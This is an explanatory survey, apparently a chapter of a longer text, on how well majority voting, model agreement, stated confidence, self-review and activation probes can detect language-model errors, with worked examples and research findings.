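P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

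If five voters make errors independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is as reliable as one voter.

Samples from a single model satisfy Condorcet's condition on any given question, because the computer makes a new random choice for each sample, but they don't satisfy it across a set of questions. Every sample for a question comes from the same probabilities, and whether those probabilities favor the right answer depends on the question. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right on 50% of the questions overall. With 101 samples, the majority is right on about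 98% of the first half and 2% of the second, which is still 50% overall.

More sampling therefore gives a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to produce. This removes errors that come from the random choice of tokens but leaves those that come from the model's weights. Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K because the right answer was the model's most common answer on many problems where a single attempt often failed. Wang and colleagues learned this by comparing the votes with an answer key.

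### What agreement alone reveals

Without an answer key, agreement can still reveal a surprising amount. Suppose three judges, which could be people or models, answer many yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, they agree with probability

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

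Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. These three figures give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. They are easier to solve if we write *d* = 2*p* − 1 for each judge, so that *d* is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The equation then becomes

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂

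so that *d*₁*d*₂ = 0.48, *d*₁*d*₃ = 0.32 and *d*₂*d*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *d*₁² = 0.64. But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8, and each leads to a complete solution.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *d*₁ = 0.8 | 90% right | 80% right | 70% right |
| If *d*₁ = −0.8 | 10% right | 20% right | 30% right |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly. In the first, judges 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions, and the second gives the same total with the two products swapped. Asking more questions would not help us choose between the solutions, because reversing which answers count as right changes every judge's accuracy but leaves the agreement rates the same. Traffic systems that used "open" as ship pilots do, to mean that the deck is up, would agree with one another as often as systems that used it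 as drivers do.

A little outside information is enough to choose between the solutions. If someone checks one randomly chosen question and finds that judge 1 was right, the odds in favor of the first solution rise by a factor of nine. People often assume instead that most judges do better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it rests on experience with similar judges and questions, and it may fail on questions that invite a common misconception.

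The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The three agreement rates imply that all three judges give the same answer on 51% of the questions. If their errors are independent and the first solution is correct, they are all wrong on only 0.6% of the questions. If they share errors, though, they could be wrong on any part of that 51%, and the recorded answers would look the same. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a result of this kind for two models and notes that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement, which go back to 1979, typically assume independent errors.

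Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong in a consistent way, and their answers look like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of shared contradictions is the highest lower limit on shared error that anyone can establish from the answers alone.

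The tests covered 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights and corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions were enough to prove only that at least 2% to 11% of them were false. On simpler factual statements, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false, so how well agreement indicates truth depends heavily on the subject.

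### Errors that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model makes the same mistake every time. They took the model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on trivia and science questions.

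Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on four models and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong answers tended to look more trustworthy than right ones. This is expected because the researchers had selected errors that did not vary at all, whereas right answers sometimes vary a little.

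If this pattern continues, checking for agreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, 15 that vary between samples and 5 that it repeats. Looking for disagreement could catch at most 75% of them. If a better model makes only 2 varying errors but the same 5 repeated ones, looking for disagreement could catch at most 29% of its errors.

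A larger study of newer models supports this. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 sampled answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The correlation between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness was always positive, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was most useful for mid-tier models with room to improve and least useful for the most consistent frontier model, whose high agreement overstated its accuracy.

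### Errors that different models share

Asking several models can help catch errors that one model makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But models from different companies can still share errors, because they are trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. It leaves out the other questions because two accurate models will naturally agree on most of them.

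| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These figures are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, which covers all the questions the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second model got right. The comparison with random choice also overstates the problem, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. But that tendency can hardly explain why one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

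Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judges another's answers, it marks the mistakes they share as correct. In their tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

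Choosing models from different families may help less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues' analysis explains why. If two models each accept a share *e* of the false claims they see, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share that both accept is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

For *e* = 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both models accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the first term does not depend on ρ. In one of their comparisons, which read each model's verdict from its internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%.

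Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent, but it was right only 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

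That study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges' errors were more strongly correlated, even between judges from different companies.

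Average correlations can also hide the most important information. In this example, two groups, each with three models (A, B and C), answer four questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that are wrong in group 1 | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Models that are wrong in group 2 | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. In group 1, every question gets a right answer from at least one model, but in group 2 every model is wrong on question 1, so even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would fail on it.

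Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading ones from mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or other choice among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the 67 models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

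Two studies from late 2026 found that models share errors on ordinary tasks. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified 100 examples from mathematics tutoring sessions by what had gone wrong for the student. The paper measures agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. Those labels are open to dispute, because the two raters had agreed with each other less than the models did. But the models' errors also tended in the same direction, which suggests a common bias.

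*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four systems to search companies' annual reports for numerical thresholds in their loan conditions. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. Where all four systems had found a threshold, these models confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports. Where all four had found none, these models found one in 16 of 220. Agreement was therefore much better evidence for the presence of a threshold than for its absence. The cause of the 16 misses seems to have been either the text the systems received or how they defined a threshold, because in no case had they simply overlooked a clause in front of them. A fifth system working in the same way would therefore probably have missed the same clauses.

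### Training on the majority answer

Developers can also use the majority answer to train a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program compares each of the model's answers with an answer key and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which needs no answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and the program rewards the answers that match the most common one.

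This can work even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and in ten attempts the model answers 12 four times, 15 once and five other numbers once each. The program treats 12 as correct, so it wrongly rewards four attempts and wrongly withholds a reward from the correct one. It correctly withholds rewards from the other five, so half of its decisions are right. If training then leads the model to answer 12 nine times and 15 once, all ten decisions will be wrong.

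Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, observed this deterioration when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by TTRL. At first about 95% of the reward decisions were correct, but this fell to about 80% as the model's answers became more alike. The majority answer was right on about 70% of the problems and did not improve. The model still scored higher on tests after training, probably because it had learned to give on the first attempt answers it could previously reach only by voting. This kind of gain ends once the single answers are as accurate as the majority answers.

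An engineer without the answer key would have seen only rising agreement and rewards. In Pan and colleagues' tests, discarding problems with low agreement improved the labels at first, but as training made the answers more uniform, fewer problems fell below the threshold and the advantage disappeared.

Their own remedy, CoVerRL, has the same model also act as a verifier, which reads a solution and judges whether it is correct. Training repeats these steps:

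1. The model produces 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The verifier examines up to eight of the solutions that reached that answer. If it does not approve more than half of them, the program drops the problem.
3. The verifier trains on equal numbers of solutions with the most common answer, which it should call correct, and with the rarest answer, which it should call incorrect.
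4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries to correct it, and the program rewards corrections that match the label.

The researchers trained three small models on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives each model's average accuracy after it had a chance to revise its answers.

| Model | Before training | After TTRL | After CoVerRL |
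|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.1% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% during training, and more than 90% of reward decisions remained correct. Even at the end, the verifier rejected just under half of the wrong solutions, up from about 22% at the start, while rejecting only about 5% of right ones. The balance in step 3 was also essential. A related method without it produced a verifier that rejected almost everything, and the model's accuracy collapsed.

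CoVerRL improves the model more than voting does because a written solution contains more evidence than its final answer. A verifier can find a false step in a solution even when its answer is the most common one, just as someone can spot a slip in a long subtraction without knowing the result. When the researchers removed the verifier's reasoning, the verifier soon produced little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and its judgments were much less accurate. This suggests that the method suits mathematics better than questions such as whether a bridge is open, where the only error may be an outdated report. On graduate-level science questions, training made the Llama model's verifier slightly less accurate, though the two Qwen verifiers improved.

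The verifier also learned what counts as correct from the majority answers, which were right on most of the training problems. If they had been wrong on most of them, the same procedure would have trained the verifier to approve mistakes and reject correct answers. The two solutions for the three judges posed the same ambiguity. Pan and colleagues could tell that the majority answers were mostly right because their mathematics problems came with an answer key.

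## A model's confidence and its second look at an answer

Besides comparing its answers with one another, a model can report how confident it is in an answer, or reread the answer and revise it. How well either check can work depends on why the model produces false statements.

### False statements from true text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

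Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model (one trained only to match text) should be expected to produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof connects producing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid statements and errors.

Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the training source and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is

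share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how much of the model's output and how much of the training source lies above the threshold. It is small if the model is well calibrated.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each implies that the model produces errors. Suppose it accepts 10% of the possible errors and rejects 30% of the true statements. Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of the model's output. If δ is near zero, about 30% of the output must fall below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that 30% is errors. So if errors greatly outnumber valid statements, about 40% of the output is false.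 The classifier's failure rate on the mixed test is the average of 10% and 30%, or 20%, which is half the model's error rate and explains the factor of 2.

The theorem compares a model with its source, and it concerns truth only because it assumes that the source is entirely true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defines a fact as whatever the source can contain, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source lacks it. Real training text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further.

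### Birthdays seen once

Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. Suppose a training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday was not in the text.

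This estimate comes from Alan Turing. Items that appear only once in a sample were nearly missed, so their share indicates how much the sample missed. The model may have memorized every birthday it saw once. Its errors will mainly be on birthdays it never saw, where a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

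error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. In the example, *s* is 20%, and the next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A well-calibrated base model would therefore be wrong on at least 18% of the questions. With only a thousand training statements, the third term would exceed 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

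A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the training objective discourages this. Suppose the training text nearly always follows such a question with a date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, its loss when the text names a date rises to about 10.5. Training therefore favors naming a date. The resulting model meets its objective as well as any model could, even though nearly all its statements about these people's birthdays are false.

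Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever these cover and otherwise output "I don't know". It would make no errors if the database were accurate, but it would model human-written text very poorly. The theorem applies to base models because their training rewards them for matching such text.

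### Rewards for guessing

In the later stages of training, developers could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical one that never does.

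Some school examinations deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same and include a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

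which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right then expects 0.5 points from answering, while one that is 30% likely to be right expects to lose 6.

This explanation rests on an argument about incentives. The paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and found fewer false statements. But the argument does not depend on how a model works. It also applies to a model that can search the web, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the research for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered, but that a model can always abstain.

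To abstain at the right times, however, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

### What a confidence figure measures

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it computes for its possible answers, or from a number it writes when someone asks how sure it is.

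The probabilities a base model computes tend to be well calibrated. If they were systematically too high or too low, adjusting them would reduce the model's loss, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to the share of right answers before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. However, the loss measures how well the probabilities fit the training text. If 40% of the sentences that name Australia's capital named Sydney, a model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 40% would match the training text perfectly.

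A confidence figure that a model states in its answer is further removed from any measurement. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) observes that such a figure is just more text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. Stated figures can still be informative. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that they work better than token probabilities for some chatbots, and treats each figure as one noisy observation.

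Researchers often evaluate a model's stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is that confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The following models are hypothetical.

| What the model states | Answers that are right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, correctly in each case | 60% | 0.15 |
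| Always 25%, while guessing among four options | 25% | 0.19 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its figure never helps a user decide which answers to trust. The model that guesses has the lowest accuracy but scores better than the first two because its stated confidence matches its low accuracy.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with confidence set to the true odds of being correct, and two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

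A narrower experiment found that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each with its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Random matching would be right a third of the time. When the prompt gave no background, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, higher confidence was either unrelated to being right or associated with being wrong. The experiment used only three texts, chosen to contradict a stereotype, so it cannot show how common this is. It does show that the same stated confidence can accompany very different accuracy in different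 models.

Calibration has to be measured against correct answers. An engineer can ask a model questions with known answers, find that it is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and lower its stated confidence to match. This correction may stop working if users ask different kinds of questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that even a well-calibrated model can make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it outputs.

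### Answer, critique, revision

To review its own work, a model first answers the question, then criticizes its answer in response to a second prompt and writes a new one in response to a third. The revision prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original logic. The process may repeat, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

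Early reports of success were misleading partly because of the rule for when to stop revising. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some experimenters had used a program that compared each attempt with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the attempt was wrong. Under this rule, someone guessing on a question with four options would always reach the right answer within three revisions if they never repeated a guess. Reflexion, a well-known method, checks answers against the key in this way, as Li, Wu and Boulet note in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026). Huang and colleagues found that without the answer key, the models of the time often did worse after reviewing their reasoning than before.

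Review can lower accuracy because it exposes right answers to change. If a model is right on a share *a* of the questions, and review corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones, then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured these rates for eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Review corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, review would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 53% but lower it from 90% to about 88%, with a break-even point at about 73%. This does not predict the results of better models, which may spoil fewer right answers, but a model that is usually right has more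 right answers that a careless review could spoil.

Their method divides review into separate tasks. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time, then judges whether its answer is correct. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step and restarts from the point before it. When the researchers used the answer key to judge whether the answer was correct, the method improved results by 15% to 31%. The models could often find their mistakes once they knew there was one. Restarting from before the first mistake was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting from after it. The researchers identified the first mistake by comparing the verdicts of three Claude models, so the 2.7 figure depends on those models' judgment.

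The models were much less reliable at judging whether there was a mistake at all. Their verdicts were 70% to 87% accurate in every round of review, but over successive rounds the models caught more of the wrong answers and recognized fewer of the right ones. Suppose 50 answers are still under review, 40 wrong and 10 right. A model that rejects 38 of the wrong answers and accepts 2 of the right ones gives 40 correct verdicts out of 50, or 80%, but sends 8 of the 10 right answers back for rewriting.

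The procedure probably causes part of this decline. An answer leaves the process as soon as the model accepts it, so the correct answers that remain include ones the model has already wrongly rejected and is likely to reject again. The practical problem is the same whatever the cause, because without an answer key, the model's verdict determines when the process stops.

### When a second look pays

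Another way to use a model's verdict is to have the model produce new solutions until it accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

A verifier's gain, meaning how much accuracy improves when only the solutions it accepts are kept, can be very different from the accuracy of its verdicts. If 90% of a model's solutions are right, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its gain is zero. A useful verifier has to reject wrong solutions more often than right ones.

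Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, more from verifying those of related models, and most from verifying those of unrelated ones. Better problem solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong solutions. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes, which fits the finding that related models share errors.

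The newest models in the study may have gained little because they had already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. These phrases do not prove that the models really checked their work. If they did, the first review had missed the remaining errors, and a second review by the same model would often miss them too.

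The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these two studies and may be better at recognizing right answers, but they will not necessarily correct more of their remaining errors. Lee cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, apparently because the stronger models' errors were deeper. In Lee's own experiment, the models had to explain their choices after learning who had written each text. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, although it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six when it had no background information. Being able to describe the mistake once it had the right answers had not helped it avoid the mistake.

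Training can improve self-correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods based on reinforcement learning. SCoRe trains a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R trains it to judge and correct its answers. Li and colleagues achieved a similar effect without changing the model's weights. They collected questions that a model had got wrong, had a stronger model explain the errors, and discarded explanations that led to wrong answers. For each new question, they added the most relevant remaining explanations to the first model's prompt. Average accuracy on nine sets of problems rose from 61% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 64% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B.

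In Li and colleagues' method, the model had no answer key for the new questions, but the notes depended on answer keys for earlier ones. A review that looks entirely internal can therefore rely on earlier external checks. Those checks are a legitimate source of reliability, as a factory test is for a fuel gauge, and they give the most assurance on questions like those in the training set.

### Where the error came from

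How an error arose helps explain much of this pattern. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out, checked each letter and found one D. The prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, and more processing was enough to extract it. Spelling and counting would not have produced Adam Kalai's birthday, because it can't be worked out from the question.

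| Source of the error | Example | What a second look can do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in processing | Counting two Ds in DEEPSEEK | Repeat the work more carefully and correct it |
| Information that the model never had | A birthday missing from the training text | Reveal that the answer was a guess, so that the model can abstain |
| False information in the training text | Sydney as the capital of Australia | Very little, unless other stored information conflicts with it |
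| A change since someone recorded the data | A bridge that closed after the last message | Point out that the message is 20 minutes old |

A second look is most useful where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, one multiplication is enough to check that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051. The same is true of Sudoku and of 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the goal is to find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations, but checking one only requires going through the list. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on these puzzles and on school and competition mathematics than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. To check a claimed birthday, a model needs to know the real one, in which case it would probably have answered correctly the first time.

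Kalai and colleagues' inequality implies that a model whose probabilities cannot separate valid statements from errors will produce errors, but it does not imply that a model which produces errors cannot recognize them. For example, a model may produce many wrong factorizations and still reject each one by multiplying the factors. But if birthdays follow no pattern and were never in the training text, the model can neither reliably produce the right date nor recognize it.

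Under the data processing inequality, an answer, its critique and its revision together cannot contain more information about a fact than the model's weights and prompt do. But a single answer may use only part of that information. A model might give Sydney as Australia's capital, yet correctly answer "Canberra" when asked separately where the country's parliament meets. Including that question in the critique could expose the conflict.

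Samanta and colleagues tested a form of review in which the model lists the facts and calculations that its answer relies on, turns them into questions, and answers each one without seeing the original answer. It then compares the results. This raised the share of wrong answers that the models caught from 55% to 59%, without making them reject more of the right ones. Hiding the original answer prevents the model from simply agreeing with it, but the new answers still come from the same weights. If the training text had also placed the parliament in Sydney, the two answers would have matched.

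## Looking for truth in a model's activations

Resampled answers, confidence figures and critiques are all more text from the model. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes before it produces any text. If a model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital but answers "Sydney" because so many people write that, something in its activations might still mark the answer as false.

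A model's activations are the numbers in the vectors that its layers compute for each token. Researchers usually take the vector of the last token, since it can carry information from the whole sentence. A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns this vector *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe but not the model. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

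### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find such a direction without telling the probe which statements are true. They reasoned that training could give a model internal states related to truth, because truth is useful for many tasks, even if the model sometimes outputs falsehoods. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values:

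1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train the probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that make this loss as small as possible:

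loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the other term rewards confidence. The loss is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5; 0.05 when they are 0.9 and 0.2; and zero when they are 1 and 0.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after adjusting for a bias towards one option, and probes trained with the correct answers were right 83.7% of the time. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS stayed above 82%. The researchers had hoped for this kind of result, in which the probe still finds right answers that the model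 no longer gives.

### Other features with the same loss

A probe that gave 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one would also have a loss of zero. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction represents truth, like the two solutions for the three judges. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true end without one, presumably because joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always produces a false statement.

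A larger ambiguity would remain even with conjunctions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature that sorts questions into two groups. The probe only has to give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other. Each column below describes a probe with a loss of zero.

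| Question | Probe for truth | Probe for falsehood | Probe for what many people think | Probe for questions about animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The theorem shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training does find. They asked the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was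 positive. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, without representing her opinion.

In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not state her opinion on the case in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers expected of Alice on companies, while remaining accurate on other topics.

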